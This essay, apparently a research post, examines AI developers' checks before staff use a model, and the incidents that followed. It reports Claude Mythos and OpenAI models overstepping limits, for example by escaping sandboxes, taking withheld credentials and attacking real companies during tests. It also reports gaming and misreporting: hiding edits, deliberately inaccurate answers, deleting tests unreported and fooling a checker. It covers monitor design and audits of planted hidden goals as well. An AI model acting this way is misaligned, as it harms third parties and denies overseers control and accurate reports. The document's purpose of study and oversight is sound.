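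A longer test would solve only some of these problems. Ten more days would allow more sessions and time to repair broken tests, but the investigator would still struggle to fake a long session, and the group would still be small. Replaying real prompts is probably the most realistic of the dozen checks, but staff wrote those prompts for earlier models. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous routes. If staff give a better model harder jobs and watch it less closely, the replayed prompts will be less demanding than the work they actually give it.

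### The incidents that followed

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment. Nearly all of them, including every severe one, involved early versions of the model. The model shut down other people's evaluation jobs and publicly posted an internal user's code-related file against that user's wishes. In several cases it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and source control. In another, it edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Once it came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions prohibited, then worked on the problem separately and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate.

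The best-known incident happened in a behavioural test of a version that staff were already using. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also published details of its escape on several obscure public websites. It did not reach its own weights or any internal system. The test did not require real internal use, so it could have been run before staff started using the model.

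Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable means to try to do what users had asked, and was not pursuing a hidden goal. Its interpretability work indicated that the model often represented such actions internally as rule-breaking. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them.

An automated review of training had flagged Mythos Preview for escalating its own access in about 0.2% of episodes, but Anthropic could not tell how that would carry over to real work. In every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations, all versions in use looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The added danger came from what the new model could do and the jobs it was given, so a check that only tested whether it behaved better than its predecessor would have let it through.

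Much of the evidence came from offline monitoring, in which automated tools review records of internal use afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanies the system card, covers this monitoring. The tools found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs) and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. They also found a less sinister problem, in which the model shared confidential material with employees through web pages that outsiders could open. The final model occasionally did this too, and Anthropic added filters against it.

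Outside partners who tried early versions of the model on a small scale reported no serious alignment incidents. They probably gave it fewer and less varied tasks than Anthropic's staff did, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of alignment.

Anthropic changed the training and considers the final model greatly improved. It also extended its tests so that the investigator can now give the model real tools on isolated computers and include copies of Anthropic's own codebases.

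### Whether Anthropic repeated the test

Anthropic promised to repeat the test for future models, with rehearsals and more evaluations inside the software that staff use to run agents. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), which mainly assesses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, includes a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process", so the one-off test had apparently become a named procedure by then.

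It is less clear how long the later reviews lasted, or whether any model failed one. The June system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no separate section on a test before internal use, although it includes an evaluation of the model's honesty on Anthropic's own infrastructure. It also lists shortcomings such as trying to pass off code as a human's to avoid a second review, and reporting a production release as healthy without checking it properly. A day of security testing could easily miss failures like these. Amodei later described holding back one frontier model from full internal deployment, which suggests that testing could at least slow a model's introduction.

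A lighter check may be enough for some models. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such a model lets staff do little that they couldn't do before, so most of the danger would come from a change in its behaviour.

Problems have continued to appear after the early checks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or accessed data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered these actions much less severe than the breaches it had disclosed over the summer.

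Outsiders know about most of these failures because the company chose to publish them, so a developer that published less would look safer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was surprised by how much the company had revealed without having to.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model also exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. According to OpenAI's July 2026 account, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

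The model's persistence led to the GitHub incident. Its user had told it to report its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions were to submit through GitHub. The model followed the public instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up on submitting. In a half-hour test, the new model would have appeared contained too.

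In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to its problem. It tried to recover them, and when a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It wrote openly, in both its comments and its reasoning, that it was circumventing the check. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

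OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new adversarial tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has checked it, and it gave users a better view of what their agents were doing.

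OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to its user's other machines, and tried to log in to colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

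OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, which is encouraging. Replaying known failures is a weak test of the safeguards, because OpenAI designed them around those failures and the model doesn't always repeat the same action when the situation recurs. OpenAI also found that improvement on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in production, which is better evidence. However, these tests can cover only failures that have already happened, or similar ones.

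Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who described the model as "a well loved system" and thought it boded well that the company had taken it down even though this slowed internal progress. The episode is a useful precedent for a gate because it shows that a developer can withdraw permission after staff have come to rely on a model.

### Breaches during the tests themselves

The day after OpenAI published that account, it announced the Hugging Face breach, in which models cheated on a test of their hacking skills by breaking into the company that hosted the answers. The breach happened during testing, before any internal-use gate. Anthropic has since built a test for its own models that draws on parts of the attack.

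Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records and found similar cases. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

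Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September that described four incidents involving seven runs. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January.

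Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, after its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant records. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case of similar severity.

Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence against relying on longer audits to solve the problem. Anthropic had assessed the model much more fully than a 24-hour check allows, and in June rated its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. The company now says that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Because the incident happened during pre-deployment testing, a record of the behaviour probably existed, unnoticed, when Anthropic published its assessment.

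Containment has since improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent evaluations found that models had used several misconfigurations in Anthropic's sandboxes but had not compromised anything outside them. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, which would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true.

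### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its transcripts, independently each time. The chance that *n* transcripts contain at least one instance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *p*)^*n* must fall to 5%. When *p* is small, that requires

*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

The table applies this to the rates Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. Most of these rates are upper limits, so the true number of sessions needed could be higher. The last column gives the number of hour-long sessions that would have to run at once, without a break, to finish within 24 hours.

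| Behaviour | Published rate | Samples needed | Simultaneous one-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating access during training | about 0.2% | 1,500 | 63 |
| Getting around restrictions in internal use | below 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,250 |
| Clear dishonesty in internal use | below 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 62,500 |
| Clear cover-ups in Claude Code | below 0.0001% | 3 million | 125,000 |

The middle two rates are per completion, and a long session can contain many completions, so testers would need fewer sessions than the table suggests if misbehaviour were spread evenly. But it clusters in certain situations. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when a fault stopped it from finishing. Testers can therefore learn little about how a model behaves when something breaks from thousands of sessions in which nothing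 did.

Anthropic's standard audit of 2,300 sessions has about a 21% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of sessions, and would have about a 0.5% chance if the behaviour occurred in 0.0002%. With ten times as many sessions, the chances would be about 90% and 4.5%. A large developer could probably run 30,000 short sessions in a day if it set aside the computing power. Running 1.5 million in a day looks out of reach, since the whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, which went on throughout post-training, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted transcripts.

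Long sessions make the problem worse. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Only two 10-hour runs fit in a day if they run one after another, and a 34-hour run doesn't fit.

Someone also has to recognise the failure. If an automated monitor raises a false alarm on one transcript in 1,000, a set of 1.5 million transcripts that contains about three real cases will also produce about 1,500 false alarms. Reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 250 hours. If the monitor catches only half of the real cases, testers need twice as many transcripts to have the same chance of catching one.

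Testers can get around these numbers by choosing a scenario that makes the behaviour more common. Anthropic later built an imitation of the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, two runs give a 96% chance of seeing the behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30% of runs, so nine runs would give about the same chance. A day is plenty of time for this. But Anthropic knew what to imitate because the incident had already happened, and it had never before tested a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. The company is also cautious about its replication, in which the models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated before they did any harm.

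At the 20,000 sessions a day assumed earlier for a company's staff, ordinary internal use would produce 30,000 sessions in a day and a half. It would take 75 days to produce 1.5 million, longer than the 42 days between Mythos Preview's internal opening and its limited release. A sample big enough for a 95% chance of at least one instance would contain three on average, and all of them would occur during real work.

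### Internal use as a test

This record can be read as showing that early checks are too weak to serve as a final gate, and that a model should face much more testing before staff use it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, accept that testing beforehand is necessary but don't think that control can centre on it. They favour staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures, and authorisation that the company has to renew. They are also worried by tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which researchers showed Mythos Preview a transcript already partway towards sabotage. The model did not start sabotage unprompted, but it continued such attempts at twice the rate of earlier models and usually did so covertly.

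Anthropic and OpenAI lean towards the view that internal use is itself a test that no earlier audit can replace. Their experience partly supports this. Within weeks, real work revealed failures that a dozen checks had missed, and both companies used them to improve their models and safeguards. Anthropic says that a model's behaviour in long sessions on connected computers is still hard to evaluate without real deployment. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If they are right, keeping a model from staff for 90 days would make it look safer but leave it largely untested in the conditions that produced these incidents.

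Internal use is a good test only if the company notices the failure and can undo the damage. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission, but other people had already copied the idea. Anthropic learned only months later that its models had attacked outsiders, which casts doubt on its ability to notice failures. The comparison with internal use isn't exact, because the attacks happened in separate test environments and Anthropic monitors internal use. But monitoring catches obvious failures more easily than subtle ones. None of the attempts to get around restrictions that Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview were subtle, and subtle attempts would have been less likely to be detected.

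The 24-hour test still seems worth having because it is short and could have stopped a model that was openly willing to steal its own weights. Nobody knows how often it would stop a more dangerous one. Mythos Preview passed, and Anthropic has seen no sign of a hidden goal in it since, so the pass was probably correct on that point. But one correct pass doesn't show that the same checks would catch a model with a hidden goal. To estimate how often they would, Anthropic would have to run the test on models it knows to be dangerous.

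Until there is better evidence, a pass like this supports limited permissions and close monitoring more than general access. Mythos Preview, for example, could have spent a few weeks working only on copies of code, with no access to other people's jobs or the public internet. Several of the incidents would then have done little harm, and Anthropic would still have learned from them. Such restrictions wouldn't have revealed whether the model had hidden goals, and neither would ordinary internal use, since a model with such goals can behave well for as long as staff are watching.

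## What interpretability can establish before internal use

Researchers can use interpretability to look for a hidden goal even in a model that behaves well whenever staff are watching. Whether this helps before staff get access depends on how often the tools find a hidden goal when there is one and how much of the work researchers can finish in the time available.

### How each tool serves an audit

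The cheapest tool is a probe. To build one for evaluation awareness, Anthropic generated pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, with one of each pair stating outright that it is a test. Researchers run the model on both sets, record its activations and subtract the averages:

*v* = (mean of *h* over the test prompts) − (mean of *h* over the matched prompts),

where *h* is the list of numbers at one point in the network. To score a new activation, they multiply it by *v* entry by entry and add up the products. A high total means that the model is representing something like the difference between the two sets. This takes so little computing that a company can check every token. However, the two sets may differ in ways that have nothing to do with testing, and the probe picks those up too. Anthropic found its probe noisy and only weakly correlated with what its activation verbalizer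 found, so it was most confident about transcripts that both tools flagged.

A probe can only answer a question that somebody thought to ask. Dictionary learning starts without one. The sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant, the *d*s are the entries of the dictionary and the *f*s, nearly all of them zero, give the strength of each entry. Researchers work out what an entry means by reading the texts that activate it most. Anthropic used such entries to choose which of Mythos Preview's training transcripts to read.

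In one of those transcripts, a coding task involved deleting files, but a bug had left the model without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing activated while it considered doing so. The solution was valid, and a behavioural test would have recorded a success. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

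An activation verbalizer gives the auditor sentences to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains one. They make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

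‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

small, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. Both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, because without this the verbalizer writes nonsense. The rebuilt activations account for about 30–40% of the variation in the originals after the practice and 60–80% after full training. If another model can rebuild most of an activation from a text, the text must contain much of what was in it.

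But this procedure does not reward the text for being true. The verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. It gets themes right more often than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more often true than claims that appear once. Researchers can establish this only for claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors mostly want to know what the model was doing with the text, and they have no source to check those claims against. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 320 out of 320 in matching explanations to the right conversation, but that test covered only facts that could be checked against the conversations.

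Researchers can get some evidence about a model's processing by intervening in it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the text had described a plan that affected the output.

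Steering against evaluation awareness also intervenes in the model, to check whether a test result would hold if the model didn't recognise the test. Anthropic built three directions, for being tested, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when unobserved. It subtracted each one from the model's activations at about a tenth of a typical activation's size, roughly the most it could use before the outputs became odd. Then it reran the behavioural audit and compared the results with runs that used random directions, since any disturbance might change behaviour. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test should behave worse when steered this way.

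### What the tools added for Claude Mythos Preview

Using the verbalizer, researchers found that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of being tested in about 29% of transcripts. They applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming response, and excluded scenarios that themselves mentioned testing. Signs of evaluation awareness, usually unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The percentage of transcripts is higher because one turn is enough to count the whole transcript.

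In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market, and a user asked it to buy highly enriched uranium. It refused, reasoning about nuclear proliferation. In the transcript, the model appeared to refuse for good reasons, but the verbalizer's text described a safety evaluation.

Anthropic also ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of real coding work as a control. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed signs of test awareness. That is good evidence that the tool's readings are not just fabrications, although real work with higher stakes might produce more false readings. Tests on Opus 4.6 support the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that measured awareness fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and rose or fell as they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. On seven of 16 evaluations, the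 verbalizer found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts when the model had written nothing about it.

They warn that such percentages are useful only for comparisons. A reading of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. In one evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the verbalizer found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because researchers had applied it to only 50 of several thousand tokens. The 29% figure could also be too low or too high.

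Steering helped estimate how much Mythos Preview's recognition of tests had improved its results. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in an early version, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The model became more willing to help with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without steering. This makes it less likely that the good test results concealed much worse behaviour, provided that the three directions used for steering captured most of what recognising a test involves.

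The tools also found signs of rule-breaking that were missing from the model's written reasoning. In one case, the model used an exploit to edit files without permission and set the exploit to delete itself, explaining in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer's text for that step was "cleanup to avoid detection", and a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another case, the model was told to avoid macros (small automation scripts) but used them anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to true. The verbalizer's text described the variable as a trick to fool a checker, although the model had written nothing like that.

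Interpretability tools can disagree about the same transcript. In one case, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify the tests, and did not mention this in its report. The verbalizer produced text about a possible grader at roughly a tenth of the positions in the transcript, but no grading feature was active in the sparse autoencoder. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to have learned the feature. An auditor with only the sparse autoencoder would have found no sign of a grader in the model's activations.

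Even a feature that is clearly active can be hard to interpret. In one episode, the model searched for credentials it did not have. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made this search less common, because the model refused to continue more often. Weakening the feature also made the search less common, because the model tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad behaviour more likely. The feature seems to represent both the dangerous idea and its badness, so it can be active before either the act or a refusal. In similar experiments, steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, which surprised Anthropic.

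### How much of this took place in the first 24 hours

Staff with interpretability expertise took part in the 24-hour test. Among the checks Anthropic describes, the repeat of the behavioural audit with evaluation awareness suppressed clearly used interpretability. This check suits a short deadline because the contrasting prompts can be written in advance, calculating the directions takes little computing, and the rest is an automated audit that runs in parallel.

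The 29% figure and the analyses of cover-ups come from the full assessment, which took many hundreds of expert hours, with people reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. Some of this work could not have been done in the first day with any number of experts, because it depended on incidents that had not yet happened. The cover-ups that researchers analysed occurred in employees' coding sessions after internal use had begun. Researchers also took real transcripts of destructive actions, cut them off just before the damage, and had the model continue many times under different kinds of steering.

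Monitoring training transcripts did not depend on internal use, but its warnings were hard to extrapolate to real work. The white-box findings, which rely on a model's internals, therefore mostly helped Anthropic understand problems after something else had revealed them.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

When an auditor finds nothing in a real model, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers get round this by planting a secret in a model and testing whether others can discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with reward hacking. Their model had learned about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which grade AI systems during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. The researchers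 trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated without knowing the secret found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. All four teams examined a model with a hidden problem, so the experiment did not measure how often auditors would report a problem in a model that had none.

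Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor and a variant of the same model. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data, but agents with a verbalizer could find the root cause without it. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Noqta, a technology site, reports a success rate of 12–15% with the verbalizer and under 3% without. If these second-hand figures are right, agents with the verbalizer still failed at least 85% of the time.

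The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers read. A verbalizer that read a layer just before the midpoint produced text about reward-model bias, but one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview also read a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Models differ, so this doesn't show that Anthropic missed anything, but an audit that examines a single layer can fail just because of which layer it examines.

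AuditBench itself is much larger, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

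The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool was black-box, meaning it used only the target model's inputs and outputs. It had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue. White-box tools did worse, and whether they helped at all depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on the success rate |
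|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | weaker | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing it | weaker | almost none |
| Documents describing it | stronger | down by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations showing it | stronger | down by 3.8 percentage points |

Interpretability helped in some cases. Ordinary chat revealed a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, but two of the black-box tools revealed it in 15. The agent also used some tools badly or followed false leads from them. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often falsely admitted to misalignment, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

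AuditBench does not directly measure how often auditors raise false alarms, since every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Its scoring still gives an idea of the problem, because a successful report can contain nine wrong guesses and a real auditor would not know which guess was right. Most of the authors work at Anthropic or took part in its fellows programme, so their unfavourable result for Anthropic's kind of tool is more credible than a favourable one would be.

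White-box methods are better suited to finding some secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests. Deliberate underperformance is one of the traits a company most needs to rule out before internal use.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on speed. An activation oracle resembles a verbalizer, but it answers questions about activations instead of producing free-form text. Training one took 10 GPU-hours for a small model and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, or about 11 hours on eight GPUs. Once it is trained, the auditor only has to ask it questions. On models that follow hidden coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the figures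 were 21% and 4%.

An oracle is quick to build and use, but about four in five of its answers about the secret word were wrong. Anthropic's own oracles have hallucinated confidently, and their scores moved by as much as ten percentage points when researchers reworded the question. An oracle is a good source of hypotheses to test in other ways, but that testing takes up the time the oracle saves.

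Later work has made the verbalizers more reliable but has not solved this problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this during a short final stage of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the text vague and hedged. They also found that longer training could make a verbalizer worse at some auditing tasks even as it got better at reconstruction. Verbalizers still take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. Averaging activations over a stretch of text takes less compute but can hide a signal that appears at only one point.

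### No evidence of a hidden goal

After its 24-hour test, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. That statement describes the result of a search, and its value depends on how good the search was. Let *p* again be the chance that a model has a dangerous trait and *q* the chance that an audit detects it. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, the chance that a model which passes still has the trait is

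*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

The table assumes that auditors start out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal.

| Chance that the audit detects the goal | Chance that a model which passes still has it |
|---|---|
| 22% (average across tools on AuditBench's hardest group of models) | 8.0% |
| 58% (best tool across all of AuditBench) | 4.5% |
| 91% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a frontier model. A real audit has hundreds of expert hours, several tools and the company's training data, and its investigator models are stronger than Haiku 4.5. But a frontier model may be much better at concealment than a Llama model with planted behaviour. Auditors in experiments also know there is something to find, which probably keeps them looking longer.

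False alarms make a positive result harder to use. If 10% of models have hidden goals, and an audit detects 58% of those but also flags 10% of the models without one, only about 39% of the flagged models have a hidden goal. A team that has investigated several false alarms may be quick to dismiss the next alarm.

To show that a model has no hidden goal, auditors would have to account for everything in it that could produce one. Current tools are far from allowing this. Even if a verbalizer's text captures 60–80% of the variation in an activation, auditors don't see the remaining 20–40% and can't tell whether it matters. The sparse autoencoder that lacked a feature for grading had a gap of this kind.

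A full assessment with white-box methods can also miss other kinds of serious problems. The June assessment of Mythos 5 included automated monitoring of activations and steering against evaluation awareness, but it did not reveal to Anthropic that the model's misalignment could be as severe as its attack on outside systems showed. As far as anyone knows, the attack did not involve a hidden goal, but an internal-use gate should catch reckless models as well as scheming ones.

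### Finding a disposition before it shows

The strongest hope for interpretability is that it could reveal what a model would do in situations it has not yet encountered. Amodei expressed this hope in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which argued for a race to understand models before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

Some experiments support this. On the model with the fictitious Oxford study, the verbalizer's text mentioned reward-model bias even when the prompt was only a general question about the model's hidden goal. Sometimes it named the study, although the verbalizer's training text contained nothing about it. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the oracle identified the subject of that training from a harmless prompt. A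 developer could do something similar by comparing two snapshots of a new model.

A strategically deceptive model would lie if asked about its goals. But a verbalizer learns to put the whole content of an activation into words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it might reveal what the model would conceal.

Researchers planted the secrets in all these models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so a goal that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training may be much harder to detect. They trained a variety of models partly for this reason, and white-box tools did worst on those that most resisted confessing.

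The more basic objection is that activations exist only while a model processes a particular text. If a goal becomes active only under some condition, it may leave no trace in activations recorded under others, even though the weights can produce it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several activation-based methods, including verbalizers, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In their own tests, improvements to the verbalizer didn't help it detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that activations carry little information about what a model would do if something were different.

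The evidence from Mythos Preview fits this distinction fairly well. The tools could often detect that the model represented an action as a violation while taking it, but they were much less useful for explaining why it was inclined to take such actions. Anthropic struggled to trace changes in behaviour during post-training to particular internal representations, and had more success searching the training data for similar commands. A tendency to push past obstacles may not be stored as a goal that a tool could read.

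Scheming is a more promising target, because a model that is deceiving its developers has to represent the deception at some point. But it only has to do so when the deception is relevant, and auditors have to be examining the right layer at that point in the right transcript. Interpretability can therefore strengthen a case for internal use that rests mainly on limiting the model's permissions, but it cannot yet support the claim that the model would be safe with broad ones.

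### Probes as monitors at OpenAI

If an auditor can't find a disposition in advance, a company can at least watch for it to appear. OpenAI does this with activation classifiers that inspect every token during training. Business Today reports that these classifiers are the first layer of monitoring for all of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and for its internal use of Codex.

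When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet through the DNS flaw, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because the system detected the breach live and OpenAI had not built the system around it. In both cases the alert came after the model had got out. A half-hour delay is short for a break-in that takes days, but it would be too long if the model needed only a minute to do something irreversible.

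Layers like these can also miss more than a single monitor would. If the automated investigators see only what the probes pass on, and each layer catches 90% of the real problems that reach it, the combination catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Probes detect patterns that resemble their training examples, so a new kind of misbehaviour may not trigger them. Training a model to avoid the alarms is also risky, because the model could learn to misbehave without activating the probes. Anthropic says it never used its own feature activations as a direct training signal.

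This kind of monitoring gives a company some assurance that it will quickly notice familiar kinds of trouble, including trouble the model hasn't written about. If the monitor raises no alerts, that shows only that no such pattern has appeared in the work so far. Monitoring is useful for deciding whether to continue a training run or keep a model in service, but it can't replace examining the model before staff connect it to anything sensitive.

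### The 2027 target and the models of 2026

In his 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff ten months before 2027 began. OpenAI's long-running model was in use by May 2026, and the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified finished training between July and October. Even if Anthropic meets the goal on the first day of 2027, all of these models will predate the tools meant to examine them.

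"Most" is also a modest standard for a check before internal use. If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and a tool that detects 51% of hidden goals finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. Reducing it to 1% would take a detection rate of about 91%, which researchers would have to demonstrate on models that resemble the ones they are worried about. The 2026 experiments have not come close to that.

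### What can start on an earlier snapshot

Developers can't count on better tools arriving in time, but they can start using the current ones earlier. Before training starts, they can write the contrasting prompts for probes and search their own training data. In the experiment with the fictitious Oxford study, agents that could search only the pretraining data found the cause easily. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they tended to look in the post-training data, which didn't contain the study.

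| Step | Earliest start | What to do again on the version staff will use |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | when the data exists | search anything added since |
| Writing contrasting prompts | before training | recalculate the probes and steering directions |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | a post-training snapshot | check that important features still have the same effects |
| Training a verbalizer or oracle | an earlier version of the model | test it on facts that auditors can check |
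| Reading flagged training transcripts | during post-training | continue until training ends |
| Audit with evaluation awareness suppressed | a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot | run the whole audit |
| Explaining failures in real work | after internal use begins | not possible before the gate |

There is evidence that an interpretability tool built on one version of a model can work on another. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on the original models and used them on altered versions without further training. Anthropic likewise made its verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

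But the older the snapshot, the more the auditors may miss. The causal effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found that awareness of being graded increased during training, so a measurement on an early snapshot would have underestimated it. A verbalizer made from an old snapshot may also lack knowledge that one made from the finished model would have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their verbalizer from the model they were auditing, and point out that it therefore had implicit knowledge of the planted documents.

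A developer that did all the preparation in advance could spend the last day or week before internal use running the tools on the version it plans to use and reading what they flag. People would still have to do much of that reading. If Anthropic left the hard cases to Claude, it would be relying on a model closely related to the one under audit.

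## What company policies and laws require before internal use

Developers could do much of the preparation for an audit before staff get a model. Their own safety policies and a few laws determine whether they have to. These policies and laws tend to attach duties to "deployment" or "use", so when a duty starts depends on what those words cover.

### When testing becomes use

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and a few definitions explicitly include internal use. But a company can adopt the narrower reading until a regulator or court rejects it.

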